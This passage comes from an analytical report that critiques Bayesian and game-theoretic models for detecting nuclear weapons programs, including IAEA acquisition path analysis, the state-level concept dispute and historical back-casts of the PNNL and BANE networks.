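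Carr also concludes that officers give too little weight to electronic sensors, but the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, eight of the ten officers preferred a reconnaissance team's report to a sensor report for deciding whether armored vehicles were present, and seven of those eight had given probabilities that supported their choice. In a third experiment, six of seven officers preferred the reconnaissance team, although the sensor was more informative in six of the seven networks.

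Another study covered the six months before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. A military historian supplied the probabilities, and Carr entered the warning signs in order. The probability of hostile intent began at 30% and rose to 32% with a limited build-up of air defenses, 45% when reserves mobilized, 47% as the air defenses grew, 52% when forces massed and 61% when foreign citizens left. Carr points out that the historian already knew the outcome. The network also rested on the assumption that Egypt and Syria were acting together, but according to a history that Carr quotes, one of Israel's mistakes was that it never linked their two build-ups.

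Thirty-one officers and six people with intelligence experience then worked through the same events. They ranked the signs by importance, and Carr compared each person's ranking with the diagnosticity implied by their own probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, only two people scored above 0.9, and nobody in the intelligence group scored above 0.33. The tables in the Pacific Northwest propensity model were fitted to three experts' rankings. If those experts were like Carr's participants, their rankings may not have reflected what they believed about the individual indicators.

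All these comparisons measure whether people are consistent with their own probabilities, not whether they are right. Carr describes two earlier trials that tried to test accuracy. A 1972 study found that Bayesian forecasts were not significantly more accurate than ordinary ones, although they left a clearer record of how analysts had reached them. Another study followed several possible conflicts from 1974 to 1976, but it couldn't measure accuracy because no hostilities began during that time.

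### Letting software read the evidence

Software can take over part of this work. In one version of IKE, messages arrive in a "mailbox" for the relevant node, and an analyst reads them and decides what to enter. Another version monitors a remote canyon road with cameras and seismic, acoustic and radiation sensors. Software converts their signals into findings, so most of the evidence needs no analyst. The network then estimates whether a moving object is a vehicle or a pedestrian and whether it is suspicious. Engineers can measure such a system's error rates by driving known vehicles past it, but there are too few known secret weapons programs to test a proliferation model the same way.

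Documents are harder to process than sensor signals. Baker (2014), in *Signature Discovery*, reports a related project in biological forensics that used text mining to look for institutions with experience of a particular laboratory practice. A Bayesian model combined the findings from journal articles with experimental data. In a test on 52 hand-labeled documents, it scored 0.7 ± 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.5 ± 0.1, so the two ranges overlap. Today's language models process text far better than the tools of 2014, but a developer still needs documents with known answers to test them.

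The need for automation is clearest in trade data. *Identifying Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Trafficking* (White, Lewis and McNeil, 2015) calls these data "too large and too diverse for human cognition alone". Software can search the records, sort them by node and do the first reading. People still have to judge whether two reports come from the same source, how often a source is wrong and whether someone has planted the evidence. They also have to deal with false alarms. If a program scans a million shipments, of which ten are illicit, and wrongly flags only one innocent shipment in a thousand, analysts will have to check about 1,000 innocent shipments to find the ten.

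## Finding the routes that inspectors should cover

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by not estimating the probability that a state is cheating. In the IAEA's method, acquisition path analysis, analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain weapons-usable material and estimate how likely inspectors would be to notice the use of each one. The shortage of past cases matters less for this method, but it requires other estimates, and the hardest to get is the probability of finding a plant that the state has not declared.

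### From single facilities to whole states

From the late 1980s, the IAEA followed Safeguards Criteria that fixed the amount of inspection for each type of facility and material. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the deadlines for detecting a sudden diversion. Inspectors had one month for material that a state could use in a weapon fairly directly, such as separated plutonium, three months if such material was still in irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needed more processing. The criteria also set the probability of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

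These rules concentrated on facilities that states had declared. In the early 1990s the agency learned that it had failed to detect Iraq's secret program, and it began to look at each state as a whole. Since 2004 it has called this the state-level concept, which it first explained to its members at length in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013).

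### Listing the paths

An acquisition path is a series of steps that ends with nuclear material suitable for a weapon. The analysis does not cover designing or building the weapon. Its technical basis is the physical model, the agency's catalogue of the materials and processes that matter for proliferation. Listner, Canty and colleagues write in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that the catalogue also lists indicators for each process and how probable each indicator is if a state is carrying out that process. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability of each indicator if the state is not carrying out the process, which experts would have to estimate.

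In its 2014 document, the IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One possible path has four steps:

| Step | Site | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Declared | Diversion of declared uranium |
| Make the uranium into targets for the reactor | Undeclared | Secret manufacture of targets |
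| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared | Misuse of the reactor |
| Separate the plutonium | Undeclared | Secret reprocessing |

The state needs all four steps (an AND gate), so inspectors can expose the path by detecting any one of them. Suppose two steps are at declared sites, where inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each, and two are at undeclared sites, where the chance is 20%. If these chances are independent, inspectors have an 84% chance of detecting the path (1 − 0.5² × 0.8²). The two declared steps alone would give 75%. A path with only two steps, both undeclared, would give 36%. Inspecting declared facilities therefore helps to expose secret ones, but only on paths that use both.

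The agency then decides how much effort to put into detecting each step. It considers what the state is technically able to do, how close the material is to weapons use, how many paths include the step, and how well inspectors can detect it. Reprocessing, for example, is part of every plutonium path, so evidence about it is useful for all of them. Considering how well inspectors can detect a step saves money, but it could lead them to neglect steps that are hard to detect, which a state that wants to cheat would prefer.

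Finally, the agency chooses its methods. For a state with only a reactor, the obvious path is to divert spent fuel and reprocess it secretly. To look for the reprocessing, inspectors could visit additional sites, take environmental samples at research institutions and study what is known about the state's research.

### Standard times and targets

In 2019 the agency began a project to make these analyses more consistent, and in 2024 it finalized a new internal procedure, which *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) describes. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing roughly the amount of material needed for one weapon. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge that a state would need to build and run such a facility.

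Analysts use these standards to estimate how long each path would take. They call a path near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. Short paths that involve sensitive material or processes get higher detection goals. Analysts then set targets for each step that together meet the path's goal. If the goal were 90%, for instance, a 70% chance of detection at each of two independent steps would be enough, because 1 − 0.3² is 91%.

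Standard times make the results easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. Hymans's history of weapons projects suggests that bad management can add a decade to a program, and times based on a model facility leave out such delays. Underestimating the time is probably the safer error for inspectors, because a path that takes longer than expected gives them more time to detect it. The bands also classify a path of 23 months as near term and one of 25 months as medium term, although nobody can estimate the time that exactly.

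By mid-2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits per year stayed the same or fell, while the focus of the work within a state sometimes shifted. The procedure had to fit the existing budget, so it mostly redistributes effort.

### Drawing the paths as a graph

Listner and colleagues wanted a more formal method that would let other analysts check every step. They draw the possible paths as a graph. The nodes are forms of material, such as natural uranium or separated plutonium, and the arrows are the processes that turn one form into another. Because the arrows represent physical changes instead of probabilities, the graph is not a Bayesian network.

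Each edge belongs to one of four types: diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing at a secret facility, and undeclared import. If a state has no enrichment plant, the modeler removes the edges for misusing one. The modeler always keeps the edges for secret enrichment, because any state could in principle build a secret plant.

Experts grade each edge from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries developing new reactors, published these three measures in 2006 as part of a method for evaluating how well nuclear energy systems resist proliferation. Designers can use them to compare facilities, but a safeguards analyst also has to consider that a state might avoid a well-protected plant and build a secret one elsewhere.

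The average of the three grades is the weight of the edge. Software follows every sequence of edges from the starting point to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights to get the length of each path. Here are two paths with invented grades:

| Path | Step | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Divert spent fuel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reactor | Reprocess it secretly | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
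| Enrichment | Import uranium secretly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enrichment | Enrich it secretly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reactor path has a length of 3 and the enrichment path a length of 4. The value of success on path i is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of path i:

$$d_i = \frac{l_1}{l_i}$$

Success is therefore worth 1 on the reactor path and 0.75 on the enrichment path. The software keeps the less attractive path, because the state may prefer it if inspectors are watching the other.

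The formula has two awkward consequences. The shortest path always has a value of 1, so an industrial power and a country with hardly any industry expect the same reward from their easiest paths. The values also depend on how finely the modeler divides the work. If the modeler split secret enrichment into two steps with a weight of 3 each, the enrichment path would have a length of 7 and a value of only 0.43, although the real task had not changed.

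### A game with two paths

The final stage is a game between the state and the inspectors. The state either complies or takes one of the paths, and the inspectors choose which steps to try to detect. Let β be the probability that they miss a violation. The state's expected payoff from path i is

$$H_i = d_i\,\beta - b\,(1-\beta)$$

where b is the cost of getting caught. If the state complies and there are no false alarms, its payoff is 0.

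Suppose that b is 2 and the inspectors can afford only one of two plans at a time:

| Plan | Chance of missing the reactor path | Chance of missing the enrichment path | State's payoff, reactor path | State's payoff, enrichment path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the reactor | 10% | 90% | −1.70 | 0.475 |
| Search for secret plants | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | −0.90 |

If the inspectors always watch the reactor, the state gains by enriching secretly, and if they always search for secret plants, it gains by diverting spent fuel. But suppose they choose at random, watching the reactor 40% of the time and searching 60%. The state's expected payoff is then −0.44 on the reactor path and −0.35 on the enrichment path, so it does better to comply.

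This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy alone. The state would lose by cheating, and the inspectors cannot do better because there is no violation to catch. Any mix in which the inspectors watch the reactor between about 20% and 65% of the time has the same effect. This holds even if the state knows the proportions, as long as it cannot tell which plan the inspectors are using.

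Listner and colleagues measure how effective an inspection strategy is by adding 100% to the inspectors' payoff at equilibrium. That payoff is 0 if the state complies without a false alarm and −100% if it cheats with no chance of detection. The example scores 100% because its payoff is 0. The researchers can also run the game with different budgets to find the cheapest strategy that still deters cheating. In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016), members of the group use the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a case study.

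The path list leaves out a state's motives, but the game includes some of them through b, the cost of getting caught. If b were 1 instead of 2, no mix of the two plans would deter the state. That cost depends on a government's allies, its trade and how much it cares about its reputation. Giving every state the same b treats them equally, but it probably overstates how much detection would worry a government that is already under heavy sanctions. False alarms lower the payoff from complying, so a state that expects to be accused anyway has less reason to comply.

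### The chance of finding an undeclared plant

The least reliable number in the example is the 60% chance that a dedicated search finds the enrichment path. Inspectors can calculate how likely they are to notice missing material at a declared plant, because they know what is there and how accurately they can measure it. But a secret plant could be anywhere in the country, and signs of undeclared imports could be anywhere in the world. It is also unclear which signs would be relevant.

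A change of two percentage points in the chance of finding the enrichment path can reverse the result, and no real estimate could be that precise. If the chance is 32% instead of 60%, some mixes of the two plans still deter the state, and effectiveness stays at 100%. At 30%, no mix deters the state, so it cheats and effectiveness falls to 14%, assuming a detected violation is half as bad for the inspectors as an undetected one.

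Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate the probability of detection. The simplest is to start with the figure for declared facilities, where the full set of measures gives a 90% chance of detection. They assume the same 90% for secret sites if the agency does everything it can there, and reduce it in proportion if the agency does less. Half the measures would give 45%, which is enough for deterrence in the example, but a third would give 30%, which is too low. They admit that validating these figures is practically impossible.

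Another option is to apply Bayes' rule to the indicators in the physical model and raise an alarm when the probability of a secret activity passes some threshold. Modelers can then simulate many cases and count how often the alarm fails. But the result depends on the prior. Suppose an indicator appears in 60% of states with a secret plant and 5% of states without one, and the threshold is 50%. With a prior of 10%, the indicator raises the probability to 57%, which triggers the alarm, so the chance of detection is 60%. With a prior of 2%, the indicator raises the probability only to 20%, so the alarm never sounds and the chance of detection is zero. To treat states equally, the agency would have to use the same prior for all of them, which Listner and colleagues concede hardly reflects reality.

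Modelers could also use past cases to estimate the share of violations that inspectors missed. There are few cases, and the count can include only those that eventually came to light. If inspectors caught four violations and missed two that others later exposed, they appear to have missed 33%. If three more are still secret, the true figure is 56%.

The last approach divides the agency's information work into planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and passing on the results, and estimates the chance of an error at each stage. If each stage has an independent 10% chance of losing a vital clue, the chance of keeping it through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Dividing the work this way helps managers see which stages to improve, but it requires five estimates instead of one.

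Listner and colleagues argue that without some estimate of what the search for secret facilities achieves, the agency cannot justify how it divides its budget between that search and declared facilities. This is a fair point, since any budget implies such an estimate. But a single estimate is not enough when the answer can change between 30% and 32%. The agency would do better to run the game over a wide range of values and prefer strategies that work across most of that range. The researchers themselves planned to study how sensitive their results are to the inputs.

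Stomps (2025), in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge*, proposes using the accounts of declared material as evidence about secret facilities. Stomps divides a model of a fuel cycle into the operating details of its facilities, the fuel cycle itself and what an observer would see. A simulation can predict the observations if only they are unknown, but if the inputs are unknown, a Bayesian analysis can use the observations to estimate how likely each path is.

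Suppose a hidden plant would cause a certain discrepancy in the accounts 40% of the time, and ordinary measurement error would cause it 5% of the time. With a prior of 1%, the discrepancy raises the probability of a hidden plant to 7.5%. Engineers can simulate the 40% and measure the 5%, so fewer of the numbers have to come from opinion. However, the accounts provide little evidence about a secret program that never touches declared material. The method also estimates whether a state is using a path, not just whether it could, so it needs the kind of prior that acquisition path analysis avoids.

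### The dispute over the state-level concept

Under the old criteria, two states with the same type of facility and agreement could expect the same inspections, but under the state-level concept the number and intensity of inspections can differ because the states' capabilities differ. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, nobody seriously challenged the concept until Russia did in 2012, and other states shared some of Russia's concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that governments asked which states the concept would cover, whether the agency could vet so much information, and whether its long investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere.

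The Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov set out the objections at a safeguards symposium in October 2014. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014), he warned that the concept could make safeguards a tool for pressuring some countries and rewarding others for loyalty. He was especially worried about information from third parties, which might include false allegations or come from intelligence services that wanted the agency to check their leads. Russia wanted the agency to use such information only if the source provided it openly, and to be ready to defend it before the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency.

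Berdennikov also objected to the six factors that the agency uses to adapt its approach to each state. They are the state's safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state, its fuel cycle and technical capabilities, the quality of its nuclear accounting, the inspection methods that are practical there, its cooperation with the agency, and the agency's experience in the country. He called the last two subjective and the factor for capabilities so vague that it could include almost anything.

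The IAEA had replied to many of these concerns two months earlier. It said that path analysis is a structured technical method, that the agency considers the same six factors for every state, and that the concept gives it no new rights. It also said that the overwhelming majority of its information would still come from states and its own inspections, and that it checks information from other sources. Berdennikov welcomed several of these assurances, including the promise to leave weaponization out of the analysis.

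The agency has the stronger argument about the paths themselves. Whether a state has a reactor is a matter of fact, and it is reasonable to inspect a state with a one-year path more often than a state with a ten-year path, whatever their politics. This rule may give a rich country with no interest in the bomb more inspections than a poor one that wants it badly, but it applies equally to both.

Russia has a stronger point about cooperation. Inspectors can record objectively whether a state sends its reports on time, but whether it has been helpful in clearing up an anomaly is partly a matter of opinion. Listing paths and judging states are also less separate in practice than in the definition. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014) explains that the agency's state evaluation groups use path analysis both to plan inspections and to evaluate all the information about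 a state. Planted evidence is a danger for such an evaluation, as it is for the route networks. But Russia's remedy would probably deprive the agency of much genuine information, because few intelligence services would hand over a report that they had to defend in public.

The argument has continued, though less over the analysis itself. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018) records that in 2017 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, again welcomed the assurances about the concept. But Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had drifted apart for about a decade over how the agency was adapting its safeguards. Russia was still among the thirteen countries whose experts helped with the new procedure. The IAEA now says the procedure lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

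By mid-2025 the agency had covered 45 states. All of them have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the agency had already concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It plans next to adapt the procedure for states where it has not reached that conclusion, including some without the protocol. Both disputes are likely to be harder in those states, because inspectors have less access to possible secret sites and the states have more reason to resent extra attention.

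The agency may have to do this with less political guidance than before. In September 2026, the General Conference failed to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, which set priorities for safeguards and other work, according to Russia's mission in Vienna. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), which quotes the mission, gives no reason, so the failure may have had nothing to do with the state-level concept. Inspections are based on each state's safeguards agreement and do not need a yearly resolution. They are also a large operation. A video at the agency's safeguards symposium in November listed nearly 3,000 field verifications and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

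## Tests against known nuclear cases

Path analysis can be useful even if nobody knows which states are cheating, but a model that estimates the probability of a weapons program has to be right about real states. The usual check is a back-cast, in which the modelers run the model on data from a past year and compare the result with what researchers now believe about that year. The Pacific Northwest and Texas A&M teams did this for their networks and were satisfied with the results, but their figures support a more modest conclusion.

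### The Pacific Northwest back-cast

Coles and colleagues ran their propensity network on all the countries and years in their merged dataset. They took Singh and Way's four categories as the truth, while acknowledging that these are two scholars' interpretations. The network gives five probabilities, one for each level of propensity, so the team translated each category into five target probabilities t. The error for a country in a given year is the distance between the target and the network's probabilities m:

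$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(m_k - t_k)^2}$$

A perfect answer scores 0, and the worst possible score is about 1.41. The combined network averaged 0.73. A version with only technical inputs (nuclear technology, fissile material and economic capacity) averaged 0.83, and one with only social inputs averaged 0.86. The combined network was more accurate than the technical one in 59% of country-years. Coles and colleagues concluded that proliferation assessments need to include social factors.

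They report a test statistic of 333 for the 59% figure, which would almost rule out chance. But a statistic that large implies about 10,000 independent observations, and a country's successive years are not independent. If each of the 154 countries in Singh and Way's data counted only once, the same 59% would give a statistic of about 5, which chance would produce about one time in 40. That is still some evidence for including social factors, but much weaker evidence than a statistic of 333 would be. The results also changed when the team tried a second way of translating the categories into targets.

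### A rule that always answers "very low"

Coles and colleagues compared the combined network only with parts of itself. The last two columns of this table, newly calculated from the team's published targets, show a more basic comparison with two rules that ignore the evidence. One rule always gives "very low" a probability of 100%, and the other gives every level 20%.

| Singh and Way's category | Target, from "very low" to "very high" | Error if always "very low" | Error if 20% each |
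|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 99%, 0.9%, 0.09%, 0.009%, 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Exploring | 9%, 40%, 40%, 9%, 2% | 1.08 | 0.37 |
| Pursuing | 2%, 9%, 40%, 40%, 9% | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| Acquired | 0.001%, 0.009%, 0.09%, 0.9%, 99% | 1.41 | 0.88 |

The average error depends on the share of country-years with a program. The 2011 report doesn't give this share, but it lists sample sizes for Singh and Way's regressions of 5,215 country-years for exploring and 5,784 for acquiring. A country apparently leaves the first sample when it starts to explore and the second only when it gets a weapon, so the difference of 569 is roughly the number of years countries spent exploring or pursuing. Adding about 300 country-years in which states already had weapons gives a share of about 14%.

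With that share, always answering "very low" has an average error of about 0.18, compared with 0.73 for the combined network. This rule would do worse than the network only if more than half of all country-years had a program (51% if every one of those states already had weapons, 67% if they were all just exploring). The true share must be far lower. Even if all thirty-one countries on Bleek's list had been involved in every year from 1945 to 2000, they would make up only about 30% of a sample the size of Singh and Way's, and the rule's error would be at most 0.43.

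Assigning a 20% probability to each of the five levels gives an average error of about 0.84. The technical and social networks had errors of 0.83 and 0.86, about the same as guessing with no knowledge of the countries. The combined network did better, but a model would get the same score on a country uninterested in nuclear weapons by giving "very low" a probability of only 34% and splitting the rest evenly among the other four levels.

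A rule that never identifies a program is useless for warning. It scores well because most countries have no program and the error measure rewards assigning a high probability to that outcome. The targets also put a model of propensity at a disadvantage. A rich country with hostile neighbors may be quite likely to want a weapon someday without having any program now, yet a "moderate" rating for it worsens the network's score. A fairer test would pair a country that was about to start a program with one that wasn't, and count how often the first had the higher score. Coles and colleagues don't report such a count.

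### Sixteen countries and one miss

The team also plotted the network's estimates over time, converting the five levels into a score from 1 to 5. On this scale, the targets work out at about 1.0 for a country that is not interested, 2.6 for exploring, 3.5 for pursuing and 5.0 for having a weapon. The report discusses sixteen countries:

| Countries | Combined network's score |
|---|---|
| India, Israel | 3.0 to 4.0 for most of the period |
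| North Korea, Pakistan | within 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Iran, South Africa | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Afghanistan | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany | slightly above or below 2.0 |
| Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, Thailand | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Libya | low |

Coles and colleagues count Libya as the only miss, because the network gave it a low score while it was pursuing a weapon. That count is generous, since South Africa's score never rose above 3.2 even though it had nuclear weapons for about a decade. The team call this "not inconsistent" with a capable country that has some motivation and may or may not have acted on it yet. By that standard, no score between 2.0 and 3.2 could have counted against the network. A score of 2.4 could belong to South Africa, Iran, Afghanistan or Nigeria.

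The choice of countries also made agreement likely. The team sorted countries into four groups by whether they seemed capable and whether they seemed motivated, then checked that each group's scores looked right. But capability and motivation are the network's main inputs, so the check mostly shows that the network combines them as intended. The same limitation applies to another check, in which propensity rose when the team set every indicator to its most worrying value and fell when they set every indicator to its most reassuring one. They concede that it would be hard to judge whether the changes were the right size.

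In the plots, India and Israel scored well above Belgium and Panama, so the network can separate the clearest cases. It is much less reliable for countries between these extremes, where an analyst would most want help. Its estimates also jump in 1992 for most countries, probably because most of Jo and Gartzke's data end there.

The trial with six African countries compared the network with expert opinion instead of history. It used an earlier version of the network that lacked the node for treaty barriers. South Africa ranked first, followed by Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal, Gabon and Uganda. A random ranking would also put South Africa first one time in six. South Africa had given up its weapons long before the trial, and an internet search for its nuclear capability would mostly have turned up that history.

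### BANE on France, South Africa, Iraq and Sweden

Elmore tested the network inside BANE, the Texas A&M simulation, on four weapons programs. For each country, Elmore entered the acquired technologies in chronological order and recorded how the probability of each route changed.

France opened a plutonium production reactor in 1956. The network then gave a plutonium weapon a probability of 8.5%, slightly less than either of two uranium designs (8.7% and 10.2%), although the reactor was a strong sign of the route France took. When a plant for separating plutonium opened in 1958, the probabilities of the uranium designs fell to almost zero and that of the plutonium weapon rose to 21.6%. It stayed there until Elmore added the preparation of a test site to the network, which raised it to 100%. France tested a plutonium weapon in February 1960. Elmore concludes that a few large facilities can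 narrow down the route a state is taking but can't show how close it is to a weapon.

For more than twenty years, centrifuges had the highest probability in the network's estimates of South Africa's enrichment method. Their probability was 36% in 1952 and 78.5% in the early 1970s, after research on high-speed motors. In 1974 a West German company supplied a different technology, in which nozzles separate the uranium isotopes, and Elmore marked the components of that method as mastered. The probability of the nozzle method, which South Africa did use, rose to 77%, then to 94.3% when an enrichment plant opened in 1975. The estimate was corrected quickly, but only because Elmore had entered the answer almost directly. The same happened with the weapon design. Two designs had probabilities of about 15% each until Elmore entered South Africa's 1977 test of one of them without nuclear material.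 The probability of that design then rose to 99.4%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of over 900 for the test.

Iraq caused the most trouble because it worked on several enrichment methods at once:

| Year | Evidence entered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Work on material for the electromagnetic method | Electromagnetic 30.9% |
| 1985 | Equipment for gaseous diffusion | Diffusion 16%, electromagnetic below 8% |
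| 1987 | Electromagnetic separators | Electromagnetic 52.2% |
| 1988 | A tube suitable for centrifuges | Centrifuge almost 80% |
| 1989 | Diffusion work abandoned | Centrifuge 83.6% |
| 1990 | Better centrifuge parts and the process gas | Centrifuge 99.8% |
| 1990 | Eight electromagnetic separators running | Electromagnetic 32.6% |

These swings reflect the order of the evidence more than any change in Iraq's plans, because the network can't represent parallel programs. The 99.8% for centrifuges is particularly misleading because the enriched uranium came from the electromagnetic separators. They produced a few hundred grams at no more than 7.2%, far below what a weapon needs.

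Sweden considered nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s but gave up the idea. It got a small amount of plutonium from Britain in 1957, which raised the network's probability of a plutonium weapon to 7.8%. Knowledge of weapon design raised it to 29.8% by the end of the decade. Sweden dropped its plans for a separation plant in 1964 and for a reactor in 1970, but the network still showed plutonium as a possible route because the British material remained entered in it.

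Elmore judges that the network behaved as expected and ended with the historical outcome in all four cases. A comparison of the countries is less reassuring. This table gives the probability of a weapon of any design after the last evidence that didn't involve preparing or carrying out a test:

| Country | Last evidence | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Separation plant, 1958 | 21.6% | Tested a weapon in 1960 |
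| South Africa | Enrichment plant, 1975 | about 30% | Built weapons |
| Sweden | Design knowledge, late 1950s | 29.8% | Gave up |
| Iraq | Design of a weapon part, 1991 | 68% | No weapon |

The two countries that built weapons scored no higher than the two that didn't. This is partly because Elmore entered only major technologies for France but many smaller ones for Iraq, so the scores partly reflect how much detail the modeler included. The scores also describe technical progress, and Sweden stopped largely for political reasons. Still, an analyst using the network in 1959 to decide whether to worry about France or Sweden would have chosen Sweden.

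The starting probabilities also reflect some hindsight. After France located uranium at home in 1948, the most likely enrichment method in the network is the centrifuge, at 25.8%, but no country was yet enriching uranium that way on an industrial scale. The centrifuge is also the most likely method for the Soviet Union in 1940. The probability of a Soviet plutonium weapon is then close to zero, although the first Soviet test used plutonium.

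### Nine more cases, and a newer model

Mella ran an earlier version of the network on nine historical programs, graphed the enrichment and weapon routes over time, and concluded that it modeled the programs well enough. These results add less to Elmore's than independent tests would, because Elmore built on the earlier network and drew on the group's previous work for the tests.

Mella says that nobody can ever "sufficiently validate a network of this type", and Elmore writes that BANE's network "cannot ever truly be validated" because there are too few historical cases. Both say they instead verified their networks, which means they checked that the model does what its builder intended, not that it is right about the world. In one of Elmore's verification runs, loosely based on the Khan network, a proliferator with foreign suppliers reaches its goal in 91 steps despite two interventions,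 while one that works alone needs 112. Foreign suppliers would be expected to speed up a program, but no historical record exists to check the size of the gap.

*A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Crevar, 2024), from North Carolina State University, presents a more recent model that applies methods engineers use to study reactor accidents. A Bayesian network estimates the probability of the initiating event. An event tree then branches at each obstacle, such as international law, safeguards or export controls, according to whether that obstacle stops the country. The probability of passing each obstacle comes from a fault tree, a diagram of AND and OR gates that shows how a step can fail.

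Crevar applied the model to Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Pakistan, using both 1965 and 1990 data for Pakistan. In the results, Nigeria had little chance of producing a weapon, and Japan was able to make a simple one. Pakistan's most likely result was failure with the 1965 data and success with the 1990 data. The two Pakistan runs are the closest to a test against history, since the outcome is known, and the model got the direction right. But almost any measure of nuclear capability would have risen in Pakistan between those years. Crevar warns that the open-source data are very uncertain and that the model, which is meant to show whether a country is moving toward a program, can't predict whether it will build a bomb.

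### Evidence chosen in hindsight

The modelers in these case studies knew what each country had done before they chose which evidence to enter. A real program's records also include purchases that led nowhere, false rumors and equipment for civilian factories. A modeler who knows that South Africa used nozzles will enter the German technology and leave out most of the rest, even without meaning to cheat. The Stanford model's fit to Pakistan's history has the same weakness.

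Timing adds to the problem because Elmore enters each technology in the year the country acquired it, not the year foreign analysts found out. Iraq's electromagnetic separators enter the network in the 1980s, but inspectors didn't learn how much they had missed until the early 1990s. The Iraqi results therefore show what an analyst with full access to Iraq's secrets should have concluded. A harder test would give an analyst only the reports available at the time, including false ones, without revealing which country they were about.

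The four BANE cases also include no country without a program, and Mella's nine were all cases of proliferation. Such tests can show that a model recognizes a program, but not how often it raises a false alarm. They also give only a rough estimate of how often it recognizes real programs. If a model recognizes four programs out of four, its true success rate could still be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. For nine out of nine, the lower bound is 72%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that the evidence was chosen impartially.

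Many countries have no weapons program, so false alarms should be easier to study. If a modeler ran the network on 60 of these countries and got no false alarms, the true rate would probably be 5% or less. Even a 5% rate might be too high, because with a prior of 2% and a model that catches 90% of programs, only 27% of alarms would be real. The most useful test cases would be countries with large civil nuclear industries and a good deal of dual-use equipment, such as Canada or Belgium, while a country like Panama would add very little.

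### Iraq's aluminum tubes

The false alarm over Iraq's aluminum tubes offers a rough check. In 2002 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that the high-strength tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought another use was more likely. The Senate intelligence committee in 2004 and the presidential Robb-Silberman commission in 2005 both concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

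Elmore did not run this case, so the following is an inference from the published figures. In the Iraqi back-cast, entering a single tube suitable for centrifuges in 1988 raised the probability of the centrifuge route to almost 80%. The jump is smaller from BANE's starting figures for a country with no other evidence. The purchase then raises the probability of a centrifuge program from 6.3% to 40%, using the 10% rule for components that a country has for unrelated reasons. Also entering the process gas, which might seem reasonable for a country that had worked with it before 1991, raises the probability to 82%. An analyst who used the network in 2002 would probably have made the same mistake as the CIA.

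The 10% is wrong because Iraq was making rockets that used similar tubes, so it had a reason to buy them whether or not it wanted centrifuges. If a country in that position would seek such tubes 90% of the time anyway, the purchase raises the probability from 6.3% to only 7%. A better network would include "rocket program" as a second parent for the tubes, which would explain them as a civil power plan explains a nuclear build-up. But BANE's nodes cover nuclear work and the characteristics of the state, and a modeler can't list every other use of every part in advance. Someone also has to choose between the CIA's and the Energy Department's interpretations of the tubes, and the network can't be used to make that choice.

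One case can't show how common such errors are, and the broader record is mixed. According to an analysis on Good Authority, a political science website, US intelligence has more typically made underestimates, and the Iraq overestimate was a major exception. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveys forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and finds that most predicted too much proliferation. Both could be right, since forecasters may expect too many countries to start programs while analysts underestimate existing ones.

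The Good Authority analysis also finds that US assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex nuclear programs, and that collecting more information didn't seem to make up for this. Models that count indicators may have the same problem, because a large civil program produces many of them. Assessments tended to be more accurate where civilian technology was under safeguards.

A model has to outperform human analysts, who have sometimes done well. US analysts made judgments about foreign nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and close to 80% of those that can now be checked were correct. Their accuracy improved greatly over the decade as they learned from early mistakes. Neither the Pacific Northwest back-cast nor the BANE cases include a comparison with what analysts believed at the time, so it is hard to know whether the models would have helped.

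### Predicting countries outside the data

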